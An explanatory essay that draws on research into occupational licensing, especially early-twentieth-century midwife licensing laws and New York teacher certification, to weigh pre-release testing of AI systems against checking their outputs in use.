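# Licensing AI systems before release or checking their outputs in use: evidence from occupational licensing

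## What a license certifies and how its effect on quality is measured

An occupational license is government permission that a person needs to practice an occupation legally. In the United States, the states issue most licenses, including those for surgeons, lawyers and barbers. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues found in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2025) that the share of the workforce in jobs covered by licensing laws rose from about 5% in 1950 to over 20% today. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans held a license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and 6.4% among people in computing and mathematical jobs.

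A license rests mostly on what its holder did before starting work. A medical graduate who passes the examinations and receives a license may then treat patients for forty years. If this is good enough for doctors, it might be good enough for AI models. An examiner would test a model once, before release, and people would then rely on its work without checking each piece. Whether the comparison holds depends on why a doctor's license deserves trust and whether licensing improves the quality of work. Economists have studied both questions for more than fifty years, often in less prestigious occupations than medicine.

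Licenses expire and holders must renew them, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out. *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (Svorny, 1997) adds that some boards require further classes and that all of them can suspend or revoke a license. But renewal need not involve anybody looking at the holder's work.

### Licenses and the alternatives to them

Minnesota licenses dental assistants, while in neighboring Wisconsin a dentist may hire anyone for the job. A license permits a set of tasks, called its scope of practice, and anyone who performs those tasks for pay without the license commits an offense.

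Certification is weaker than licensing because it attests competence without barring uncertified people from the work. Anyone may repair cars, for example, but only those who meet the standard may call themselves certified mechanics. A private body may issue the certificate, or a state law may protect the title. Computing is the only occupational group in the federal figures where a certificate alone is more common (6.9%) than a license. Licenses and certificates are both entry credentials, meaning approvals given before work begins, whether to a person or an AI system.

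Registration requires even less. Practitioners give the government their name and address and don't have to prove any skill. Jared Meyer of the Manhattan Institute gives the example of Mississippi's hair braiders, who pay $25 and follow the state's hygiene rules.

An output check is an inspection of completed work, either every item or a sample, before or after the work takes effect. American cities inspect restaurant kitchens but do not license the cooks, and an inspector can judge whether a kitchen is clean without knowing where the cook trained. The Cato Institute, a critic of licensing, uses this example to argue that inspection is often enough.

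Legislatures have tended to move toward licensing, the strictest of these tools. In Carollo and colleagues' historical data, licensing eventually replaced more than half of the certification and registration policies, and states seldom repealed licensing requirements once they had adopted them.

### Why customers might want a license

The standard economic case for licensing starts from customers who cannot tell good work from bad. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) illustrates the problem with used cars. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75,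 so nobody buys. The same happens at any other price p, because the average quality on offer is p/2 and buyers will pay only three quarters of p. As a result, no cars are sold.

Akerlof briefly mentioned the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers as one institution that counteracts the problem, alongside guarantees, brand names and chain restaurants. Hayne Leland took the idea further in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), where he examined when a minimum quality standard leaves society better off. He found that it does in a number of cases, though it is not generally the best remedy available.

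Adding a minimum standard to the used-car example, which is simpler than Leland's own model, shows both the benefit and the danger of such a standard. If every car of quality below 2/3 is banned, all the remaining owners will sell at a price of 2. The average car on offer then has quality 4/3, which buyers value at exactly 2, so two thirds of the cars find buyers where none did before. If the minimum is raised to 1.5, the average quality of the cars sold rises to 1.75, but only a quarter of the stock qualifies. Averaged over the whole stock, the gain from trade per car is zero with no standard, about 0.44 with the minimum at 2/3 and about 0.22 with the minimum at 1.5. It would be 0.5 if buyers could see quality for themselves. Anyone who looked only at the cars on sale would prefer the stricter minimum, even though it halves the gain from trade.

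According to a summary of Leland's model on the blog Healthcare Economist, a standard helps most in markets where customers care a great deal about quality, where they keep buying when prices rise, and where quality costs little to supply. Medicine seems to meet the first two conditions but not the third. Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Existing practitioners have an incentive to do this because they are often "grandfathered", or exempted from new requirements, while they benefit from the higher prices.

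Some dispute even the qualified case for licensing. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but found that Leland's result in favor of licensing depends on an assumption about suppliers' opportunity costs. If those costs decrease, licensing is not always desirable. The finance professor Jonathan Berk, in an account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), objected that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, so driving them out mainly reduces competition.

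Licensing can also restrict supply and control quality at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. From 1980 to 2025, the American population grew by 50% and first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%, according to figures by Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. These figures suggest that the limit on places holds down the number of doctors more than any shortage of willing students does. They don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have become good doctors.

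### Three routes from a license to trust

In the used-car example, each car's quality is fixed, so a standard can only sort good cars from bad ones. People can learn and can choose how much care to take, so a license could make work more trustworthy in three ways: by screening out the incompetent, by making people train, and by giving them something to lose.

Screening works only if examiners can measure ability and if more able practitioners provide better service. Svorny doubts both for medicine. A standardized examination cannot identify the candidate who will later defraud patients, and an American medical license permits far more than its holder has been tested on. For example, the law does not stop an ophthalmologist from performing heart surgery.

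Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, analyzed licensing as a rule about inputs that requires every practitioner to make a minimum investment in training. In his model, training makes it easier to deliver high quality. The rule helps customers who value quality highly and hurts those who would have settled for something cheaper. Licensing may raise total benefits if customers cannot observe training, but if they can, it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Certification also has a drawback in the model, since practitioners may over-invest in training simply to stand out.

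Some evidence suggests that licenses change how people train. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated that licensing an occupation adds about 0.4 years of schooling on average. The average increase is small, but there is a large shift from high school and bachelor's degrees toward vocational and graduate ones. This shows that people study longer and study different things, but not that they work better.

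Finally, a license can improve quality because practitioners fear losing it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that firms keep their promises about quality largely because breaking them loses future business. A license can increase this loss, since a practitioner who loses it loses the whole occupation, but the threat has little effect unless someone checks the work. Suppose a license brings in $40,000 a year more than the holder's next-best job and has twenty years to run. Revocation then costs the holder $800,000, ignoring interest. But if a careless job has one chance in a thousand of leading to revocation, the expected penalty is $800, and a holder who saves more than that by working carelessly has no financial reason to stop.

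These routes apply unevenly to AI. Screening transfers most easily, because a model can take a long exam in an afternoon. A required standard might also lead developers to train their models better, or just to train them for the test. The threat of losing a license is harder to transfer because a model has no career to lose, so any penalty must fall on the company that built or deployed it, through loss of the permit or liability after harm.

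### How researchers measure a quality effect

The quality effect of a licensing rule is the change it causes in results for customers, patients or pupils. Nobody can observe the same market with and without the rule at the same time, so researchers use three kinds of comparison instead.

One method compares the change in outcomes in a state that adopts a licensing law with the change in a state that does not. Suppose house fires from bad wiring fall from 10 to 7 per 100,000 homes after a state licenses electricians, while fires in an unlicensed state next door fall from 10 to 8 over the same years. The estimated effect of licensing is the difference between the two declines, or 1 fewer fire per 100,000 homes. This estimate assumes that both states would have followed the same path without the law, but states do not adopt licensing laws at random. Carollo and colleagues found that the probability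 of regulation rose by over 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. An influx of competing immigrant workers also made regulation more likely. A newly organized profession may be improving its members' work regardless of the law.

Grandfathering can bias results in the opposite direction. If 3% of a trade leaves each year and newcomers replace them, only about 14% of the trade will have had to meet the new standard after five years, so a study that ends then could miss most of the effect on quality.

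Another approach compares strict states with lax ones, based on how much their rules demand in education, examinations, experience and fees. Kleiner and Soltas compared the same occupations across states, adjusting for overall differences between states and between occupations. They assumed it is more or less arbitrary that Texas licenses opticians and Louisiana does not. Going from an entirely unlicensed occupation to an entirely licensed one raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. They inferred the value of quality from what customers would pay. Greater willingness to pay offset about 80% of the price increase, so the improvement was worth less to customers than the extra they paid. When workers' losses are included, licensing destroyed about 12% of the value of the trade.

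That method has two limits that matter for any comparison with AI. It assumes that customers know what the extra training is worth to them and that bad work harms nobody else. It also works only for occupations that some states license and others do not. Kleiner and Soltas call their main findings uninformative about physicians and lawyers, whom every state licenses. By extrapolating the trend across occupations, they estimated that licensing raises willingness to pay by 50% in universally licensed occupations, enough to make it worthwhile there. That estimate is outside the range of their data, but it is a reason not to apply the average result to surgeons.

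The same comparison is tighter at state borders, where shops a few miles apart face similar customers. *Clean Cut*, a study from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing laws, compared health inspections of nail salons and barbershops this way. States with heavier licensing burdens had no better inspection results, as Wimer (2025) reported in *New Study Shows That Heavier Licensing Burdens Do Not Improve Health and Safety*. Inspectors visit all of these businesses, so the finding bears on what extra training adds where outputs are already checked, and much less on what it would add without those checks.

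The third approach compares licensed with unlicensed workers on similar jobs. It comes closest to answering the customer's question of whom to hire, but its main weakness is selection. Careful people may be more likely to get a license, in which case licensed workers would have done better work even without one. Or customers may give licensed workers harder jobs, which would make them look worse. Even a perfect comparison of workers leaves out the law's effect on people who end up hiring no one. Svorny notes that if higher prices push enough customers into doing the work themselves or into the black market, the average quality of the work customers get can fall even as every licensed practitioner improves.

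All three designs also need a measure of quality, and the convenient ones are poor. Complaints depend on customers noticing bad work, which is just what the argument for licensing assumes they cannot do. A new licensing board also gives people somewhere to complain, so complaints may rise as work improves. In 1988 one issue of the *Journal of Real Estate Research* carried two studies of licensing and complaints against real estate agents. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of earlier research, lists one as finding that licensing improved quality and the other as finding no effect. (Of the table's 29 entries, covering many occupations and measures, five are positive and three negative, with the rest mixed or null.)

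Disciplinary records are also a poor measure of quality. Professionals dislike reporting one another, and licensing agencies tend to pursue unlicensed competitors more zealously than their own licensees, according to an article at Econlib. A low rate of discipline may therefore reflect either good work or a board that rarely acts against its licensees.

Practitioners' examination scores have a different fault. If a state requires more study and scores on the licensing examination rise, the scores show that practitioners have learned more of what the state required, but not whether clients benefit. Measures such as patients' deaths or pupils' progress are much better because they record what happened to the people the license is meant to protect.

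### How much a clean test record proves

An examiner who must decide on a single candidate has less to go on than a researcher with decades of state records. There is only a run of trials, and the best possible result is that none of them fails. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, and the highest failure rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, makes that chance equal to 0.05:

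(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials show no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If a model handles 300 test cases without a dangerous error, its dangerous-error rate is below about 1% with the same confidence, which would still allow nearly 10,000 such errors in a million uses. This estimate applies only if the trials are independent and resemble the later work. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten cases provide little more evidence than the ten cases alone, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

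## Midwives in the United States, 1900 to 1940: a license that reduced deaths

The strongest evidence that a license can benefit the public comes from American midwives a century ago. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, estimated that state laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. The case suits the question unusually well because most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so a mother's survival depended heavily on that person. Midwifery had also been unregulated before the laws, so the study compares a license with no license, whereas most studies can only compare a strict license with a laxer one.

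About 650 women died in childbirth per 100,000 live births in the states and years the study covers. Around 1900, roughly half of these deaths came from puerperal fever, a bacterial infection that attendants often carried on their hands and clothes. Doctors and health officials blamed midwives, many of whom were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, while others thought that impractical and settled for licensing. The accusation was doubtful, because several studies from the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives, though doctors may have had the harder cases. The licensing laws came partly from the midwives' competitors, but they seem to have saved lives.

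### What the laws required

Illinois was the first state to require a license, in 1877. Seven more states had followed by 1900 and another 22 by 1940, along with at least a dozen cities and towns. Their requirements varied widely. Wisconsin required a diploma from a midwifery school with at least twelve months of instruction, followed by an examination. The 1926 examination had twelve questions, including how to tell whether the baby's position was normal and what to do about severe bleeding until a physician arrived. Mississippi officials judged an applicant's character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases, but required no schooling or examination.

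Many laws also regulated the work itself. Several states barred midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a physician when labor was abnormal. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2016) collects local ordinances that show practice could vary considerably. From 1907, New York City required twenty supervised deliveries and could inspect a midwife's home and equipment at any time. Jacksonville, Florida, examined its midwives but gave them free instruction and did not test literacy. Syracuse licensed midwives but, according to the state health department, did not supervise them systematically.

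### The comparison

The 2020 study uses the before-and-after comparison between states described earlier, with yearly death counts from the Census Bureau. It has 1,296 observations, each for one state in one year, and 18 of the 22 adopting states have data from both before and after their law. The basic equation is:

ln(M_st) = β0 + β1·L_st + β2·X_st + v_s + w_t + ε_st

Here M_st is maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in state s and year t, and L_st is 1 if midwives needed a license and 0 if they did not. v_s accounts for lasting differences between states, and w_t accounts for changes that affected the whole country, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. X_st contains other factors that changed at different times in different states, including doctors per head, women's right to vote and federal spending on maternal health. ε_st is the error term.

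Without X_st, the estimate of β1 is −0.076. Since e^(−0.076) is about 0.927, a license requirement is associated with 7.3% fewer deaths. Adding the other variables and a separate straight-line trend for each state barely changes the estimate, to −0.077. The standard error is 0.026, so the 95% confidence interval is a reduction of about 3% to 12%. The study's estimated effect is 43.5 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, or one fewer mother dying in every 2,300 births.

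The effect on women who used midwives must have been larger. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so a 7.3% fall in all maternal deaths implies a fall of about 18% among their clients, if the laws affected nobody else and the two groups began with similar death rates. By 1935, however, midwives attended no more than 13% of births, and the same calculation gives a fall of 56%, which is hard to believe. Part of the explanation is that most of the states that adopted laws after 1920 were in the South, where midwives still delivered many Black mothers. Even so, the direction of the estimate is more reliable than its exact size.

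### Rival explanations

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that deaths were already falling in the years before a state's midwife licensing law. Deaths were about 6% to 7% lower one or two years after the law took effect and 8% to 11% lower after five years or more.

Another possibility is that everyone was learning about germs at the time. In that case, deaths from infections unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen faster in the licensing states. The study found no effect on blood poisoning outside childbirth or on tetanus, both of which respond to antiseptic technique. It also found no declines in tuberculosis, malaria or influenza.

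Attendants could also hide maternal deaths. Puerperal fever reflected badly on whoever had delivered the baby, and some death certificates gave peritonitis or kidney disease as the cause and left out the birth. Licensing might have made this worse, because a midwife could lose her license. If so, recorded deaths from these other causes should have risen after the laws, but they did not. Deaths of women aged 15 to 44 from all non-maternal causes did not rise either. The move to hospital births doesn't seem to explain the reduction in maternal deaths, although only five states have data on this from both before and after their laws.

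Evidence from cities is consistent with the state results but weaker, and adds little to them. Across 539 municipalities between 1900 and 1917, licensing was associated with a fall of 19% to 22% in maternal deaths. Allowing for a separate trend in each city reduces the estimate to 6.7%, which is only borderline significant. This suggests that cities with licensing were already improving faster than the others. In their 2016 working paper, Anderson and colleagues had put the same estimate at about 4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

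The evidence that licensing helped infants is weaker still. In the state data, infant mortality fell by about 2.6%, which was again borderline significant, and by 9.6% among nonwhite infants. The city data show no overall effect on infants, though deaths from diarrhea among children under two fell by 9.6%. Campaigns for clean milk and breastfeeding ran in the same years, and Anderson and colleagues treat these results as less definitive than those for mothers.

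### Which requirements mattered

The study also splits the laws by type and the deaths by place and cause. Its estimates, converted into percentages, are as follows.

| Laws or deaths | Estimated fall in maternal deaths |
|---|---|
| Basic instruction was enough for a license (8 states) | 4.9% |
| Applicants had to pass an examination (5 states) | 4.6% |
| Applicants had to graduate from a midwifery school (5 states) | 12.6% |
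| Towns with more than 10,000 people | 8.6% |
| Smaller towns and the countryside | 3.5% |
| Deaths from puerperal fever | 8.1% |
| Deaths from other causes | 6.9% |

In the eight states in the first row, deaths fell even though a midwife could get a license after some basic lessons from a public health nurse or county health officer. States with an examination did no better, but the examination could still have been useful, since its added effect could plausibly have been about 7% in either direction. The five states that required a school appear to have done much better, but with so few states in each group the difference could be chance. Two of the five, Florida and New York, also accepted supervised deliveries in place of a diploma.

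The decline in deaths from other causes suggests that midwives learned more than hygiene. Their training stressed danger signs and when to call a doctor, which would help with bleeding or a badly positioned baby.

By many accounts, officials enforced the laws more strictly in cities, and the estimated effect there is more than twice the rural estimate, which is indistinguishable from zero. Deaths fell by about 9% in states with larger Black populations, while the study found no fall in other states. This is plausible because Black mothers used midwives far more than white mothers did. It fits less well with the urban result, since most Black Southerners then lived in the countryside, and the study doesn't reconcile the two findings.

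### The entry test and the supervision that followed

The study cannot separate the effect of the entry requirement from the effect of continuing supervision. Its license variable switches from 0 to 1 when the law takes effect, so it measures the combined effect of the lessons, examinations, limits on practice, inspections and fines that came with the law.

Deaths had already fallen by 6% to 7% after two years, too quickly for better recruits to explain the change. If 3% of midwives left each year, newcomers would have made up only about 6% of the occupation by then. Midwives who were already working must have changed their habits, or the worst of them must have stopped practicing. Some states also grandfathered experienced midwives, which makes it even less likely that screening at entry caused most of the decline.

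In South Carolina, from 1920, public health nurses taught midwives simple rules of cleanliness and, above all, what not to do. A nurse then watched each midwife attend four deliveries before the midwife received a permit. The permit was an entry credential, but it depended on observing real work. Midwives attended most Black births, and the state's health board later reported that between 1919 and 1928 death rates fell among Black mothers and infants and rose among white mothers and infants. These figures are unadjusted and come from the body that ran the program, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between states.

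Training and enforced rules probably did more than examinations to reduce deaths. The license still mattered, because few midwives would have had a strong reason to attend the lessons or open their bags to an inspector if they could have worked legally without doing so. North Carolina is a partial exception, since it made midwives wash their hands from 1908 and was training and supervising them by the 1920s, but did not license them until 1935. The study counts those years as unlicensed, so it may understate what rules and training achieved.

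### Later studies

Two later papers studied how people born under the licensing laws fared as adults. *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023) used American death records from 1979 to 2020 and found that these people had 2.5% lower mortality and lived 0.6 months longer on average, with the gains confined to Black Americans. *Womb to Wisdom* (2025), by Noghanibehambari, Bagheri and colleagues, found 3.2% less work disability in later life. Neither paper is a fully independent test, because both rely on the same staggered adoption by states, and *Womb to Wisdom* also uses the list of laws that Anderson and colleagues compiled. *Womb to Wisdom* does support the original study by finding that the laws did not coincide with changes in compulsory schooling, child labor rules or the supply of doctors and nurses. But it also estimates that the laws cut the share of people with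 less than a high school education by 14%. That is a lot to attribute to better midwives, and it raises the suspicion that something else was improving in the same states.

Swedish evidence suggests that training midwives reduced deaths. Lorentzon and Pettersson-Lidbom (2021), in *Midwives and Maternal Mortality*, found that doubling the number of trained midwives reduced maternal deaths by 20% to 40% between 1830 and 1894. Lazuka (2018) found that newborns in five rural parishes were more likely to survive their first month if a trained midwife attended the birth. Swedish law let untrained attendants continue wherever no trained midwife was available, so these gains did not depend on banning all untrained attendants.

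Modern American laws have had no comparable effect. Between 1989 and 2021, 27 states began licensing midwives without nursing degrees. Kiser (2024), in *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, found that home births rose by 20% to 30% as a result, with little change in the health of mothers or infants. Most of these laws opened up an occupation that the state had previously banned, and the women who responded were mainly college-educated with low-risk pregnancies, so this is not really a failed replication of the earlier result. Hall and Horwitz (2021), in *Midwifery Licensing*, argue that today's restrictive rules raise costs, add little safety and may reduce it by discouraging cooperation between midwives and hospitals. All of this is compatible with the early laws having worked, because they started from a much lower standard of care.

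### Conditions for an entry credential to raise quality

Many midwives had no formal training, but their most dangerous mistakes were known, and a few lessons could teach them to wash their hands, avoid using forceps and send for a doctor when labor went wrong. Licensing improves care much less where most practitioners already know the basics, which may be why later changes to the rules for dentists and nurses have shown little effect on patients' health.

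Families also had almost no way to judge a midwife's skill. Licensed midwives in the South attended about five births a year. At the average death rate, such a midwife would lose one mother in about thirty years, and one who was twice as dangerous would lose one in about fifteen, a difference no neighbor could have detected. By the rule of three, a midwife would have needed 300 births without a death, or sixty years of work, to show that her rate was below 1%. When failures are this rare and serious, reputation is a poor guide, and a health officer does better to look at how a midwife works than to count deaths.

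The requirements were also light enough that mothers did not lose access to care. Anderson and colleagues found no fall in the number of professional midwives after the laws, and possibly a small rise. However, the census they used largely missed the untrained women who helped at one or two births a year. A rule that drove out half the midwives could have left more women giving birth without competent help, however good the remaining midwives were.

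Enforcement probably mattered too, judging by the difference between urban and rural areas. Doctors' help probably also mattered, since a midwife who recognizes a dangerous labor still needs a doctor who will come. In *Delivering Disparity*, Purcell (2025) found that Florida's program for midwives from 1933 to 1960 spread hygienic practice but struggled to win physicians' cooperation.

Finally, a single lesson in hygiene could serve a midwife for her whole career, because clean hands prevented infection in 1940 just as they had in 1900. This advantage weakened as medicine changed. In Florida, physicians kept control of the new life-saving treatments, and the gap between Black and white mothers' death rates widened even as midwives' hygiene improved.

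## School teachers: entry certificates compared with pupils' results

American states require public school teachers to hold a license, usually called a certificate, and the test scores of a whole class provide a measure of each teacher's results every year. Researchers can therefore compare a teacher's credential with the same teacher's results. Few occupations allow this. A midwife in the rural South, for example, could work for decades before anyone could tell from her results whether she was dangerous.

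### Value-added

Raw test scores are a poor measure of teaching because some classes start far ahead of others. Value-added is an estimate of how much a teacher raised pupils' scores, compared with what similar pupils achieved under other teachers.

Suppose that scores in a city have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. A researcher uses pupils' earlier scores and family backgrounds to predict that Teacher A's class will average 60 and Teacher B's class 80. The classes actually average 64 and 79. Teacher A's value-added is +4 points, or 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Teacher B's is −1 point, or −0.05 standard deviations, even though B's pupils scored 15 points higher on average.

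Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, made such predictions for New York City with this equation:

A_it = β·X_it + γ·C_it + ζ·S_it + δ·W_it + π_gt + ε_it

A_it is the math or reading score of pupil i in year t. X_it includes the pupil's previous scores, absences, suspensions and poverty, while C_it and S_it are averages of these for the class and the school. W_it describes the teacher, including certification and experience, and π_gt adjusts for the grade and year. The coefficient δ therefore measures the average gap between groups of teachers. The average of the residual ε_it over a class is the starting point for judging an individual teacher.

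### Certified and uncertified teachers in New York

New York suited the question because a shortage had forced the city to hire many uncertified teachers. About 60% of its new teachers were uncertified in 1999–2000, but that share fell to 7% within five years as state rules tightened and the city turned to alternative routes. The largest was the Teaching Fellows program, whose recruits began teaching after a seven-week summer course and studied for their certificates in the evenings. The math analysis covers about 620,000 pupils in grades four to eight and 19,000 teachers.

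Pupils of uncertified teachers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower in math than pupils of certified teachers. But uncertified teachers tended to work in poorer schools with weaker pupils, and the gap disappeared once Kane and colleagues adjusted for this. The adjusted estimate is 0.002 standard deviations in favor of uncertified teachers, with a standard error of 0.004, so the true gap is unlikely to be much more than 0.01 in either direction. Pupils of Teaching Fellows did as well as pupils of certified teachers in math and scored 0.01 standard deviations lower in reading.

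The differences within each group were much larger. The table gives the main comparisons for math.

| Comparison | Gap in pupils' math scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Certified and uncertified teachers, before adjustment | 0.13 |
| Certified and uncertified teachers, after adjustment | 0.00 |
| Teachers in their fifth year or later and the same teachers in their first | 0.08 |
| Best and worst quarters of elementary teachers | 0.33 |

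A gap of 0.33 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. The spread was about the same among certified beginners as among uncertified ones, so certification had not screened out the weak teachers. A principal choosing between two applicants would learn almost nothing from knowing which was certified, but a great deal from their pupils' results, if these were available and reliable.

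Even here, some evidence favors certification. In their first year, uncertified teachers were 0.017 behind certified beginners in math, and the gap had closed by the third year. Formal training may have given certified teachers a small head start, though the gap could also have closed because the weakest uncertified teachers left.

The study also compares only people the city had chosen to hire. The Teaching Fellows program took fewer than 15% of its applicants, after an interview of four or five hours that included a sample lesson. So the result suggests that the certificate added little to the screening schools and recruiters already did, not that anybody could teach.

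During the pandemic, Massachusetts issued emergency licenses to people with a bachelor's degree. *Teacher Licensure and Workforce Quality* (Chi, Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, 2024) examined the teachers who entered this way. According to the summary in FutureEd's *From the Field*, their pupils' scores grew about as fast as those of traditionally licensed teachers, but pupils made less progress, especially in English, when the emergency teacher had never worked in the state's public schools. The Learning Policy Institute argues that this study and a similar one from New Jersey largely confirm the value of preparation. That is a fair reading of the result for newcomers, but the finding supports the value of classroom experience at least as much as that of the license.

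### Stricter tests and stricter coursework

A certificate that predicts little about pupils' results in New York might still improve teaching nationally by changing who applies. Angrist and Guryan (2007), in *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, explain why the effect could be positive or negative. They use what a person could earn outside teaching as a stand-in for ability.

Suppose teaching pays $50,000 and the wages potential applicants could earn elsewhere are spread evenly from $30,000 upward. Without a test, everyone who could earn less than $50,000 elsewhere applies, and their average outside wage is $40,000. A free, perfectly accurate test that excludes everyone below $34,000 raises the average to $42,000. If preparing for the test costs each applicant the equivalent of $2,000 a year, those with the best alternatives drop out and the average falls to $41,000. If it costs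 $8,000, the average is $38,000, which is worse than having no test. Real tests also turn away some good applicants and admit some weak ones.

Angrist and Guryan compared school districts before and after states introduced tests for teachers, using national surveys from 1987 to 2000. A basic skills test was associated with a 2.4% to 3.4% rise in pay for teachers with a bachelor's degree, as one would expect from a barrier to entry. They found no clear sign that new teachers had attended better colleges. The share of first-year teachers who were Hispanic fell by about two percentage points, from a base of around 5% in most survey years.

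The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on quality. About 13% of applicants failed the most widely used test. The average score on the SAT, the main American college admission test, was 46 points lower at their colleges than at the colleges of those who passed. Excluding them would therefore raise the average among new teachers' colleges by only about 6 points (0.13 × 46). The study's margins of error range from about 6 to 13 points, so it could easily have missed a benefit of that size. Applicants who passed had themselves scored an average of 224 points higher on the SAT than those who failed, so the test did measure academic ability, though not necessarily teaching ability.

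Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, found a benefit at the bottom of the distribution. They combined 37 state requirements from 1991 to 2007 into an index of stringency and compared it with the selectivity of the colleges that 26,280 teachers had attended. When stringency rose by one standard deviation, the 10th percentile of college selectivity among secondary school teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations, which means the share of teachers from the least selective tenth of colleges fell by about a fifth. The average and the top of the distribution did not clearly change. They also found no clear loss of good teachers in poor districts and no fall in the share of Hispanic teachers.

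Supporters of minimum standards would hope for this result, since it means removing some of the weakest candidates with little visible downside. It came mainly from requirements to take academic courses in subjects such as math, English and science. Tests and training in teaching methods had no robust effect, and there was no clear change in elementary schools.

The 0.14 is measured in college selectivity and New York's 0.33 in pupils' scores, so the two cannot be compared. Among the Teaching Fellows, neither a teacher's college grades nor the college's selectivity predicted pupils' progress. Larsen and colleagues cite several later studies that found a link between teachers' academic ability and test scores, and others that found none. Stricter coursework rules probably keep out some academically weak teachers, but how much pupils gain from this is uncertain.

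Evidence from other studies is inconclusive. The Institute for Justice lists eight studies on teachers in its table of earlier research. It classes one as favorable to licensing, one as unfavorable, one as showing no effect and five as mixed. The favorable study also used data from New York City.

The economist Dan Goldhaber told Education Week (2025) that there was no definitive evidence that more people entered teaching in states that waived their tests during the pandemic. An increase would be expected if entry rules deter many good applicants, but his data could rule out only large effects, and few people choose a career because of a temporary waiver. Bobby Chung and Jian Zou, in a brief for the Cato Institute, report that some districts got around a tougher entry assessment, the edTPA, by hiring teachers on temporary licenses to fill shortages that the assessment may have made worse.

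### How far one year's results can be trusted

The gap of 0.33 between the best and worst quarters is calculated as if a district knew which teachers belonged in each. In practice, a class may do badly because of a few disruptive pupils, or because a dog barked outside on the day of the test. To separate luck from skill, Kane and colleagues compared different classes taught by the same teacher. Luck should differ from class to class, so they attributed whatever the results had in common to the teacher. For elementary math, the total spread between classes was 0.21 standard deviations, and the part that persisted across a teacher's classes was 0.13.

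With one year of results, the teacher therefore accounts for 0.13² / 0.21², or about 38%, of the variation. Averaging two years of results raises this share to about 55%. If a teacher's class finishes 0.20 above its prediction in a single year, the teacher's estimated effect is about 0.08. If the average is still 0.20 after two years, the estimate rises to about 0.11.

Mistakes about individual teachers will be common. If luck and skill both follow a bell curve, about one in six teachers ranked in the bottom quarter after one year are really better than average. After two years, about one in ten are.

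Even so, the noisy measure is more useful than the certificate. Suppose a district replaces the bottom quarter after two years with beginners of average ability. The teachers who leave would be about 0.12 standard deviations below average. The beginners would lack two years of experience, worth about 0.05, so their classes would gain about 0.07 at first and more later. Choosing certified over uncertified applicants would gain roughly nothing. But the district can act only after each weak teacher has taught two classes of children, whereas a good entry test would screen those teachers out beforehand.

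The sorting of pupils among teachers is harder to correct for than luck. The drop in New York's certification gap from 0.13 to zero shows how much it matters which pupils a teacher gets, and the equation can adjust only for what the school system records. If a principal gives the same teacher the most cooperative children every year, the advantage persists from class to class and the method attributes it to the teacher's skill.

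In partial reply, defenders of value-added can point out that the certification results barely changed when Kane and colleagues compared only teachers in the same school, grade and year, so differences between schools do not seem to explain them. Kane and colleagues also cite an experiment by Decker, Mayer and Glazerman (2004), which randomly assigned pupils to teachers from Teach for America, a program that places graduates in poor schools for two years. The Teach for America teachers' pupils did better in math than other teachers' pupils and about the same in reading, much as in the New York data. This supports using value-added to compare groups of teachers, but gives less support for using it to judge an individual teacher who is given difficult pupils every year.

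Test scores also leave out part of a teacher's job. The New York study covered two subjects in five grades and excluded classes with many special education pupils. Larsen and colleagues cite research finding that value-added measures miss teachers' effects on pupils' noncognitive skills.

### Cheating in Chicago

Teachers can also alter the test results used to judge them. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and schools that failed to improve risked losing their staff. The city also began holding back pupils who missed minimum scores. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, checked pupils' answers to each question from 1993 to 2000 for signs of cheating by teachers and administrators.

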